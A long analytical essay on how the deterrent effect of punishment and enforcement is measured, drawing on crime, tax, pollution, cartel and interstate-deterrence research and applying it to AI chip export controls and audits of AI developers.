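None of these police figures isolates deterrence, because officers also make arrests, and some of the fall in crime comes from incapacitation. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare people who are all free but face different threats of punishment.

Italy created an accidental experiment in July 2006, when its parliament passed a pardon that cut up to three years from the sentence of anyone in prison for a crime committed before May. Almost 22,000 people were released on 1 August. Under the pardon's terms, anyone who committed another crime within five years would have to serve the pardoned time as well as the new sentence.

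Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) used the pardon as a natural experiment in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*. Two men with three-year sentences might have entered prison a year apart, so that on the day of the pardon the first had six months left and the second had 18. They need not differ in any other way, because the date a person enters prison is close to random. Both were freed, but if they reoffended, the second man would serve a year more than the first.

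The researchers followed 25,814 former prisoners until the end of February 2007. Each extra month of threatened prison reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.3%. On that estimate, the man threatened with 18 months was about two percentage points less likely to reoffend than the man threatened with six. People with relatively long original sentences did not seem to respond.

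The man with the longer threat had also served a year less in prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, as some research suggests, part of the difference in reoffending comes from his shorter stay. Drago and colleagues cite evidence that longer stays do not increase reoffending, in which case their estimate would be accurate or slightly too low. Either way, the study is among the cleanest evidence that people refrain from crime because they expect a penalty.

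### Certainty and severity

Drago and colleagues measured the effect of a longer sentence, so severity can deter. Nagin's conclusion, which NIJ's guide shares, is that the chance of getting caught deters more. Nagin bases it partly on the police studies above and partly on five studies of prison sentences that isolate deterrence well:

- In Florida, offenders face much harsher adult courts from the day they turn 18. Offending barely changed at that birthday.
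- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment thought that they had become more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, by about five percentage points on average. They did not report committing fewer crimes.
- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. This had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- In California, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
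- In a randomised trial, the threat of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines.

Nagin reads these as a case of diminishing returns. A few days in jail is a strong threat compared with no jail, but adding five years to a 20-year sentence adds very little deterrence. The fines trial also shows that a likely punishment must be unpleasant to deter people, since they paid because jail was both likely and unpleasant.

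Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the chance of being caught, with little on the chance of conviction or prison afterwards. Nagin suggests that an arrest alone can make someone lose a job and the respect of friends and family, whatever the court decides. He also argues that police deter crime mainly by being visible, as sentinels. Arrests per reported crime are therefore a poor measure of deterrence, because they leave out every crime that people judged too risky to attempt. Counts of chip-smuggling prosecutions likewise leave out the smuggling that was deterred.

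Recent reviews mostly support Nagin, with some qualifications. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that perceived certainty is the most important factor. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that most researchers test certainty on its own, although every punishment also has some severity and arrives after some delay. The three interact. A harsher penalty may have almost no effect when offenders expect to get away with the crime and a considerable effect when they don't. Becker's model, which multiplies certainty by severity, implies the same. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* lists 13 ways in which punishment can influence offending, eight of which increase it. The criminologist Malouke Kuiper goes further in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Do harsher punishments make society safer?*, saying that years of research have found no evidence that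 harsher punishments reduce crime. The Italian and Californian studies show that this claim is too strong. It is safer to say that harsher punishments sometimes reduce crime, usually at the low end of the severity scale.

A new study of speeding shows how much can depend on the kind of penalty. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines steeply. Drivers who were 11 or 12 km/h over the limit saw the fine go from A$183 to A$431, and they also got three penalty points instead of one. Twelve points in three years can cost a driver their licence. In the other speed bands only the fines rose. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers whom fixed cameras caught just before the change with drivers they caught just after it. In the band with extra points, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. Elsewhere they found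 no comparable fall. (That band also had the largest proportional rise in fines, so the points may not deserve all the credit.)

Raising the penalty points for the 11–12 km/h band also led more car owners to name somebody else as the driver. Owners can do this because some mobile cameras photograph cars from behind, so the police cannot always tell who was driving. Some of these owners were probably telling the truth, but the increase appeared only where the points had risen. A chip distributor who faces a heavier penalty can similarly put the sale through a front company.

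The drivers Gauriot and Wisniewska studied had all just received a ticket, so they had good reason to know the new penalty. But a year after the change, two-thirds of the drivers in a government survey could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket, and tougher penalties can hardly deter people who haven't heard of them.

For export controls, this suggests that Congress would deter few additional violations by raising the 20-year maximum sentence for wilful ones. More frequent inspections would probably have a larger effect, if distributors noticed them.

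### The death penalty

Research on the death penalty, the most severe punishment, gives reason for caution about estimates of deterrence. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States may have saved eight lives. A later team put the figure at 18. Two other economists then made a seemingly trivial change to that team's model and got 18 lives lost per execution instead.

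In the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), an expert committee reviewed the American studies and concluded that they do not show whether the death penalty raises the homicide rate, lowers it or has no effect. The committee recommended that policymakers not use the studies. It added that this conclusion favours neither side, because a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence that there is none.

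One of the committee's two main complaints was that no study had specified the alternative to execution. Studies need to measure how much more execution deters than a long prison sentence, which is what most convicted murderers get even in states that execute people. In one North Carolina study, 11 of 274 capital cases ended in a death sentence and 221 ended in a conviction with some other punishment. If states with the death penalty also have longer prison terms, or use the threat of execution to extract guilty pleas, then a comparison of homicide rates mixes these effects together.

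The other complaint was that nobody knew how likely potential murderers thought they were to be executed. Researchers calculated the risk from official statistics and assumed that potential murderers perceived the same risk. But the risk is hard to work out even for a careful statistician. Only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed. From 1976 to 2000 Texas executed 231 people and Delaware 11, yet Delaware was at least as aggressive by various measures. It executed 39% of the 28 people it condemned, compared with 31% of 753 in Texas. The National Research Council committee thought it hardly credible that someone contemplating murder would estimate the risk correctly.

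Better data could in principle fix both problems. A deeper one would remain, which is that nobody can observe the counterfactual. Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, illustrate this with just four numbers. In 1975 no American state could use the death penalty because of a Supreme Court decision. By 1977, after the court had changed course, 32 states had adopted it. These are the homicides per 100,000 residents:

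| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that adopted the death penalty | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Other states | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Homicide in the adopting states fell from 10.3 to 9.7, but this alone doesn't show that the death penalty cut homicide by 0.6. That conclusion assumes that homicide in those states would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful because homicide fell by 1.1 in states where the law had not changed (bottom row).

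A researcher who compares the two groups' homicide rates in 1977 gets 9.7 − 6.9 and concludes that the death penalty *raised* the rate by 2.8. This assumes that the groups would have had equal rates under the same law, as if the states had adopted the penalty by lottery. But in 1975, when both groups had the same law, the future adopters' rate was already 2.3 higher.

A researcher who compares the changes gets

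(9.7 − 10.3) − (6.9 − 8.0) = −0.6 + 1.1 = +0.5

so the death penalty raised homicide slightly. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it removes both of the faults above. It still assumes that homicide in the adopting states would have fallen by the same 1.1 without the new law. To apply the answer to the whole country, the researcher must also assume that the penalty has the same effect everywhere. Neither assumption is safe, since states may have adopted the penalty because they expected it to work there.

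In a country of about 220 million people, the gap between −0.6 and +2.8 per 100,000 is roughly 7,500 lives a year. Every estimate uses the same data, so the difference comes from the assumptions.

Manski and Pepper instead assume less and accept a range, which they call bounds. In 1977 the adopting states held 70% of the population, and nobody knows what their homicide rate would have been without the penalty, or what the rate in the other states would have been with it. No state's rate was above 32.8 in either year, so one can suppose that both unknown rates lie between 0 and 35.

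- If every state had the penalty, the national rate would be 0.7 × 9.7 plus 0.3 × (0 to 35), which is between 6.8 and 17.3.
- If no state had it, the rate would be 0.3 × 6.9 plus 0.7 × (0 to 35), which is between 2.1 and 26.6.

The effect of the penalty is the difference between these two rates, which could be anywhere from −19.8 (6.8 − 26.6) to +15.2 (17.3 − 2.1). That range is too wide to be useful by itself, so Manski and Pepper add assumptions one at a time. Each row below includes the assumptions from the rows above it, except any it replaces.

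| Assumption | Effect on homicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unknown rates lie between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| The effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| Apart from the penalty, the national rate changed by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to +12.7 |
| Apart from the penalty, the national rate did not change | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| Unknown rates lie between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

Even the range in the last row, which rests on some strong assumptions, includes zero. But the exercise does show that the dispute depends on beliefs about how homicide was changing for other reasons. Under the assumptions in the first two rows, anyone who thinks it was falling by at least 3 per 100,000 must conclude that the death penalty increased homicide, while anyone who thinks it was rising by at least 8 must conclude that the penalty reduced it. Two people who disagree in this way could look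 for evidence on the underlying trend instead of arguing about executions.

The same method would suit a chip rule. Suppose auditors find 40 false orders per thousand in the year before the rule and 30 in the year after. Without the rule, the second figure might have been as low as 20, if Chinese buyers had turned to chips they could get legally, or as high as 80, if demand had doubled. So the rule's effect is between 10 more false orders per thousand and 50 fewer. If trade data then show that demand did not fall, the figure without the rule would have been at least 40, and the rule prevented between 10 and 50 false orders per thousand, which would establish that it worked but not exactly how well.

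### Few actors, large organisations, rare events

The committee's two criticisms, about existing penalties and about what people believe, apply directly to AI rules. It is less clear whether the field's positive findings also apply.

Criminologists can run a randomised experiment on 1,919 streets, but very few companies train the largest AI models, so a trial of AI rules would be small. Suppose a regulator audits three of six such developers, chosen at random, and afterwards all three unaudited developers, but none of the audited ones, release a model before finishing the required risk assessment. No trial of that size could give a clearer result. Yet if the audits made no difference and those three developers would have released early anyway, the regulator still had a one-in-20 chance of auditing the other three. Any messier outcome would provide almost no evidence about whether audits work.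 The developers would also know about one another's audits, and the unaudited ones might behave better because they expected to be next.

The finding that certainty matters more than severity comes mostly from studies of individuals, many of them young or with criminal records. Researchers often attribute the lack of response among Florida's 18-year-olds to poor self-control. A company with a legal department can plan for a fine that is five years away, so the size of the fine may matter more to it than a twentieth year in prison does to a burglar. But companies act through people, and a sales manager who could lose a job as soon as an investigation opens may care mostly about getting caught. The crime studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

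Deterrence is hardest to measure when the events to be prevented are rare. The United States had nearly 20,000 homicides a year in the 1970s and dozens of states with different laws, yet researchers could not determine whether the death penalty raised or lowered the number of homicides. Anyone evaluating a compute threshold will have far fewer AI disasters to count. The distributors, freight brokers and data-centre operators who handle AI chips are better subjects for studying deterrence, because there are many more of them than developers of giant models, and they decide whether to accept a doubtful order far more often than a developer decides whether to train such a model.

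## Field trials of inspections, audits and publicity among firms

AI rules mostly apply to companies, so some field trials of companies and taxpayers are more relevant to them than the studies of street crime. Tax offices, pollution agencies and workplace inspectorates oversee hundreds or thousands of firms, so they can choose at random which ones to inspect and compare them with the rest.

### Tax audits in Denmark

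*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning them of an audit. The letters put the chance of an audit at 50% or 100%, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of an earlier draft.

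In that draft, people hid less than 1% of the income that somebody else, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax office, but roughly 37% of the income that only they reported. The latter was about 5% of total income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more the following year. The gains were small according to *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012), which puts the effect of a past audit at about 1% of income. A second source of information seems to matter more. When an employer reports the same wages, a taxpayer who hides them is almost sure to get caught, so few people try.

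Developers above a compute threshold are more like the taxpayers with self-reported income, because regulators depend on the developers' own figures. If cloud providers also had to report large training runs, developers would find it harder to hide one.

### Self-audits and visits in Norway

Telle's own trial concerned Norwegian firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. Until 2007 the country's environment agency had barely enforced its rules on hazardous substances in these goods. It then began choosing at random which of 1,975 importers to audit, and completed 534 audits by 2010. An official visited the firm and filled in a form in 114 of these audits, while in the other 420 the firm filled in the same form and mailed it back. The agency also wrote to some randomly chosen firms to tell them that audits would become more frequent and to remind them of their legal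 duties.

| Group of firms | Audits that found a violation |
|---|---|
| Visited by an official | 54% |
| Filled in the form themselves | 30% |
| Not audited the year before | 41% |
| Audited the year before | 26% |
| Received no letter | 33% |
| Received the letter | 41% |

Because the agency chose at random which firms to visit and which would audit themselves, violations should have been equally common in both groups. The self-audits therefore missed about four in nine of the violating firms that visits would have found. Some of those firms may have been unaware of the rules rather than dishonest, but either way the self-audits would have led the agency to underestimate violations.

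Firms behaved better in the year after an audit, improving by 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Deterrence does not explain all of this improvement. Inspectors also explain the rules and suggest cleaner methods, so some firms may have complied because they had learned how.

The letter had no detectable effect. Firms that received it did somewhat worse, but the gap shrinks from eight points to two when Telle compares firms of similar type and size, and either gap could be due to chance. Norwegian law allows up to 15 years in prison for environmental crimes, yet the agency normally answers a first violation with a warning and punishes only firms that ignore it. The penalty F in Becker's inequality is therefore close to zero for a first offence, so raising the probability of detection p changes almost nothing. A firm does best to wait for an inspector and then comply,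 which would also explain why audited firms improved so much. Telle could not rule out that firms simply didn't read the letter or didn't believe it. The European Commission's plan to begin with technical dialogues could lead AI developers to wait in the same way.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Before the trial described here, an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

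Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

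Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The reform cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully on plants in the reformed group than on other plants, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the usual spread in readings), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

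The legal penalties for pollution had not changed. The plants presumably cleaned up because the regulator would now learn the truth, which fits the finding from crime research that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The trial made all four changes together, so its results don't show which mattered most.

BIS requires independent laboratory tests for H200-class chips. If the seller chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors had. Choosing the laboratory at random would be a cheap remedy.

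### Random and targeted inspections

More inspections do not always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of plants, with the extra visits also assigned at random. These plants complied only slightly better. The regulator's inspectors normally chose plants where they suspected violations, so half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the ones that looked dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than these targeted ones. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

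Random inspections are still better for estimating how common violations are, because targeted inspectors go where they expect to find violations. An agency can do some of each. If it assigns 20 of its 100 inspections a year at random and the threefold ratio holds, it gives up about 13% of the reduction in pollution but gets an unbiased estimate of the violation rate every year.

### Firms that nobody punished

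If deterrence works, much of the benefit of enforcement should come from firms that hear about another firm's punishment. These firms also distort a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms. Suppose 40% of firms would break a rule if nobody inspected them. Inspections lower this to 25% among the inspected firms and to 30% among their neighbours, who hear about the inspections. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a gap of five percentage points, although the inspections cut violations by 15 points among the inspected firms and 10 among their neighbours.

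To measure how punishing one firm affects its neighbours, researchers compare unpunished firms in the same state or trade as the punished firm with other unpunished firms.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulators, using records from 1988 to 1996. They estimated that when a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a water-pollution violation across the state fell by about two-thirds in the next year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. In the second year, the reduction at the other mills was about 27%. Formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, much like the Norwegian letter. In a state with ten mills, each with an average 2% chance of breaking a limit in a given month, one fine would cut the expected number of violations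 over the next year from about 2.4 to 0.8.

The effect may be somewhat smaller than this, for two reasons. First, regulators fine mills that have broken the limits, so fines tend to follow bad years, and a bad year is often followed by a better one even without a fine. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for bad spells of up to three months, but only randomly assigned fines would remove this doubt. Second, the mills reported their own emissions. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently with an inspector present, but inspectors discussed each visit with the managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its emissions for the visit.

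*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used a penalty cutoff as a good substitute for random assignment. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade journals about any employer whose penalty reached a cutoff, usually $40,000. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson could therefore compare later outcomes at similar workplaces near each factory. The method works as long as officials did not adjust penalties to move them across the cutoff.

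Companies within about three miles of an employer whose penalty was publicised had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. An ordinary inspection has a smaller effect, reducing later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. The effect of publicity weakens with distance. In Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected all of them. OSHA can detect violations only where it inspects, but worker injuries also fell, which supports the result.

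Johnson calculates that one press release prevents as many violations as 210 inspections. Johnson acknowledged in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that this figure depends on some assumptions. It also reflects how many workplaces a release can reach. After a release, about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry take place within 31 miles. The 210 figure would be much smaller in an industry with few firms nearby.

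Where unions were weak, nearby companies did not improve. Johnson concludes that employers feared how their workers would react to the news. To deter others, publicity about an AI company would similarly need to reach people who can act on it, such as customers who can leave or victims who can sue. If BIS named a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, other distributors might worry that banks and chip makers would drop them too, but there are no grounds to expect a 73% fall.

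### Cartels and mergers that never happened

Competition authorities have tried to count the offences they deterred. In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 202 British companies and 234 competition lawyers for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's competition authority, according to The Lawyer's *OFT chief claims newly found credibility*. Lawyers are useful to survey because clients have often asked their advice before dropping a planned merger or agreement. Companies can also talk fairly freely about a merger they dropped, since planning one is legal, but they have more reason to keep quiet about a cartel.

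Such a survey produces a multiplier, the number of cases deterred for each case the authority brings. Deloitte's multiplier for cartels was at least five. London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), a later survey of more than 800 companies for the same office, put it at 28. It also estimated that each case about abuse of a dominant market position deterred 12 others, and each case about a commercial agreement deterred 40.

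Two estimates for the same country, four years apart, thus differ more than fivefold. Both rely on survey answers. The multiplier is also a poor measure of an authority's performance. Suppose 100 cartels would form if nobody enforced the law, and the authority deters 60 and catches 10, which makes a multiplier of 6. If enforcement then weakens, and the authority deters only 55 and catches 5, the multiplier rises to 11. Even then, one extra case may not deter another 11 cartels, because the firms that are easiest to deter may already have been deterred.

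The OFT had reason to welcome a large estimate of its own success. The National Audit Office, which checks how the government spends money, had criticised its efficiency two years before. The OFT could now promote a report crediting it with saving the economy about £600 million a year on a budget of £70 million. Because the OFT had commissioned the estimate itself, its position was rather like that of a Gujarat plant hiring its own auditor.

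Even if we correctly counted the deterred cartels, we would not know how much harm they would have done. Bos, Davies and Ormosi warn in *The deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* that detected cartels may not be typical of the rest. According to a Centre for Competition Policy (2017) post, economists draw most of their facts from cartels that were "undeterred but detected".

Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, use legal cartels as their counterfactual, since these show roughly what companies do when no law stops them. They estimate that enforcement deters about two-thirds of the harm cartels could do. On cautious assumptions it deters at least half, or seven times the harm done by the cartels that authorities detect. Detected cartels would then account for about 7% of the potential harm, and cartels that were neither deterred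 nor detected for about 43%. Walker (2017), writing about a review of such evidence for the OFT's successor, quotes an estimate that deterrence could prevent as much as 90%.

This method also has a weakness, because legal cartels may have formed in different industries and decades from the ones that authorities now deter. But critics can examine the assumption that the two groups are comparable more easily than a company's recollection of plans it gave up. For chip controls, the equivalent would be what Chinese companies bought while sales were legal, scaled up for the growth in demand since.

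*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a proposed international halt to the development of superintelligence, under which some AI research would become a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A fall of at least 90% would match or exceed the highest estimate of deterrence for cartels, which authorities have much more experience prosecuting.

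### Covert tests

Regulators can measure the chance of detection more directly if officials pose as violators. Scher proposes sting operations to find, among others, owners who would rent or sell their chips to a secret AI project.

Suppose officials pose as smugglers and order chips from 50 randomly chosen distributors. Ten accept, 35 refuse and do nothing more, and five refuse and tell BIS. The acceptance rate is 20%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 10% to 34%.

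A real smuggler who is refused by one distributor can try the next, so even with an 80% refusal rate, the chance that at least one of ten distributors accepts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The reports to BIS do more to discourage the smuggler. Each order has a 20% chance of leading to a sale and a 10% chance of leading to a report, so a smuggler who keeps trying has a one-in-three chance of being reported before finding a seller.

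Suppose every report ends the attempt, and three in ten lead to punishment. The smuggler with $2 million to gain and $20 million to lose then has a two-in-three chance of the gain, worth $1.33 million on average, and a 10% chance of the loss, which comes to $2 million on average. The attempt isn't worth making, even though most distributors who refuse never tell anyone.

If a covert test shows that smugglers underestimate their chance of getting caught, publishing the result would deter some of them. If they overestimate it, publication would encourage them, so a regulator may prefer to improve detection first. Covert tests can also deter distributors, because any suspicious customer might be an official.

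### Audits of chip buyers and AI developers

A trial like Telle's would suit chip buyers. BIS and a partner government could randomly assign data-centre operators to receive an unannounced visit, a self-report form or no contact. Comparing what inspectors find with what operators report on the forms would show how much operators leave out. Repeat visits a year later would show whether inspections change operators' behaviour. To measure the effect on neighbouring firms, the agencies could randomly choose which cities get inspections, then visit some uninspected firms in every city.

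The number of audits a trial needs depends on how common violations are. With about 150 firms in each group, a trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 41% to 26%, like the one Telle found after an audit. If only 4% of buyers are breaking the rules, a trial would need about 1,140 in each group to detect a fall to 2%.

There are too few large AI developers to compare audited ones with unaudited ones, but an auditor can randomly choose which of each developer's statements to check. Suppose six developers each publish 50 checkable statements a year about the safety tests they ran, and an outside team, paid from a central fund, checks a random 20% of the statements by repeating the tests. If 12 of those 60 statements turn out to be false, the share of all 300 that are false is probably between 10% and 30%. These checks would measure how honestly developers report, not how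 careful they are, although in Gujarat more accurate reports also led to less pollution.

Scher proposes 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, ranked by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. One is to place full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Auditors can visit only the organisations they know about. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods used in two leading open models required the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips (Nvidia's 2022 generation). Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

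Governments could give inspectors wide powers and then leave them unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. According to Scher, no government has ever used this power.

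## Threats between states and the cases that never arise

An environment agency can inspect a random half of its firms, but nobody can run a trial of military threats, so political scientists who want to know whether such threats work have to study past crises. Those crises are a lopsided sample. If a threat frightens a hostile government enough, that government never starts a crisis and historians have nothing to record. The recorded crises are those that some government chose to start despite the risk. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises from observing only the cases in which someone chose to act.

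### Thirty-four successes or two

In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises since 1885 in which one state (the challenger) threatened another, and a third state (the defender) warned the challenger off. Fearon (2002) reports in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that they judged the warning successful in 34 of these crises, or almost 60%. Political scientists call such a warning immediate deterrence, whereas general deterrence keeps a rival from making a threat at all.

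Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same definition of success and got a very different answer in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990). They examined 67 cases from two versions of the collection, accepted ten as genuine, and found at most two successes among the ten, both weak. In 1964 the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus by threatening to suspend aid, not to fight. In 1967 Egypt warned Israel not to attack Syria, and Israel held off for about a week.

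The two teams disagreed about how to tell whether a challenger meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour such as public threats and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historians' accounts. When the Soviet Union pressured Turkey in 1946, for example, Huth and Russett counted a threat because British intelligence had reported Soviet troop movements. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, so they dropped the case. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett replied that such documents are unavailable for many crises, and that keeping only serious challengers biases the sample.

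Lebow and Stein concluded that leaders with strong reasons to start a crisis become unable to take warnings seriously. Lebow has also called deterrence "by its very nature a seriously flawed strategy".

### Why credible threats can look weak

Fearon explains the gap without assuming that anyone was irrational. In a simplified version of the model in Fearon (1994), *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, a challenger decides whether to make a threat. The defender then gives in or resists, for instance by mobilising troops. If the defender resists, the challenger either fights or backs down, and a leader who backs down in public loses support at home.

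Some challengers are opportunists, who would like a concession but won't fight for it. Let a be the value of the concession, c the cost of backing down, and q the chance that the defender resists. An opportunist gains by making a threat only if

(1 − q) × a > q × c

If the concession is worth 10 and backing down loses the challenger 5, this holds when q is below two-thirds. Determined challengers, who would rather fight than accept things as they are, make the threat whatever q is.

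Suppose 80 opportunists and 20 determined challengers are considering a threat. The table compares a defender they expect to resist 30% of the time with one they expect to resist 90% of the time. Both expectations are correct.

| | Resists 30% of the time | Resists 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers who make a threat | 100 | 20 |
| Threats the defender gives in to | 70 | 2 |
| Threats the defender resists | 30 | 18 |
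| Challengers who then back down | 24 | 0 |
| Challengers who then fight | 6 | 18 |
| Visible success rate of resisting | 80% | 0% |

A historian who looked only at crises would conclude that the firm defender's warnings never work. Yet that defender's reputation stopped 80 of the 100 threats before anyone made them, and it gave in twice where the other gave in 70 times. (It also fought three times as many wars, so firmness has a price.)

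According to Fearon, this happened when Lebow and Stein removed from their data the crises in which one side or the other may have been bluffing. In the remaining crises, the challenger had usually expected resistance before it made its challenge, so a warning gave it no new information.

Fearon illustrates the pattern with two crises in which Germany was on the challenger's side. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts when the United States sent a large fleet to the Caribbean. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria against Serbia.

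| Defender | What the challengers expected beforehand | The warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1903 | Very unlikely to resist | Fleet movements and veiled hints, perhaps a bluff | Germany accepted arbitration |
| Britain, 1914 | Might fight, but less likely to than Russia | A late message that Berlin partly discounted | Berlin briefly urged Austria to show restraint |
| Russia, 1914 | At least an even chance of fighting | Mobilisation, which Berlin believed | Germany went ahead |
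| Serbia, 1914 | Almost certain to fight | Immediate mobilisation | Austria attacked |

The warning achieved less when it was more credible. Fearon says these cases support the theory but don't settle the matter, since the British one depends on a guess about what an earlier warning would have done. He also chose the cases to illustrate the theory.

The 58 crises allow a harder test. If Fearon is right, warnings should fail more often when there were visible signs before the crisis that the defender cared about the threatened state. They did when the two states were allied or geographically close. Defenders that supplied arms to the threatened state were less likely to fight, and their warnings were more likely to succeed, which also fits. Trade doesn't fit, because defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight and their warnings were more likely to succeed.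 Three out of four is a fair result, although Huth and Russett had already found the pattern for alliances in 1984, so it was not a new prediction.

Later researchers have given the argument some support. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) used a new collection of crises from 1895 to 1985 and found results consistent with the argument. Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006), reanalysed the Huth and Russett crises with a model that correctly predicted more than 96% of the challengers' decisions. They again found that alliances seemed to make warnings fail. But they lacked the data to model the decision to make the threat, and the selection argument depends on that decision.

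Success is also harder to define than either team allowed. In the Munich crisis of 1938, Britain and France signalled that they might fight for Czechoslovakia, then conceded part of it to Hitler, who did not attack that autumn. Fearon argues that governments use threats to bargain, so a warning can succeed by reducing what the challenger gets. Chip controls raise the same difficulty. If smuggling falls after BIS steps up enforcement and also lets Chinese companies buy H200s, both the threat and the concession may have contributed.

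### Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has applied the selection argument to a policy that, like export controls, relies on economic penalties. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries pursuing nuclear weapons. Before then, a government could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish a friendly country.

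Counting only the sanctions that the United States imposed makes the policy look poor, because it leaves out any countries that the threat of sanctions deterred from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Once a country had begun a programme, sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14%, according to Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* with his reply. Miller points out that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat persuaded the countries with most to lose not to start.

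Suppose 40 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions stops 30 of them. The other ten start, and sanctions stop one. The success rate is 10% if we count only the ten that were sanctioned, but 78% if we count all 40, because the policy stopped 31 of them.

Now suppose the same 40 governments don't expect sanctions. All 40 start programmes, and the same 31 give up after sanctions are imposed, so the visible success rate is 78%. Once governments learn to believe the threat, that rate drops to 10%, although the policy is no less effective and now spares 30 governments from paying for a programme and facing sanctions. An evaluator who judged the policy by its visible success rate would recommend scrapping it when it began to deter.

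South Korea and Taiwan fit this account. Both depended heavily on the United States and had started weapons programmes before Congress acted, when they had little reason to expect sanctions. They gave up the programmes under American pressure. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to the stock market, where an expected change in interest rates barely moves prices on the day because investors have already acted on it, while a surprise can move them a lot.

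Miller also tested the argument statistically on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. After the American laws came in, countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or troops were less likely than others to pursue a bomb. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of the worldwide decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions.

### Other reasons for fewer bombs

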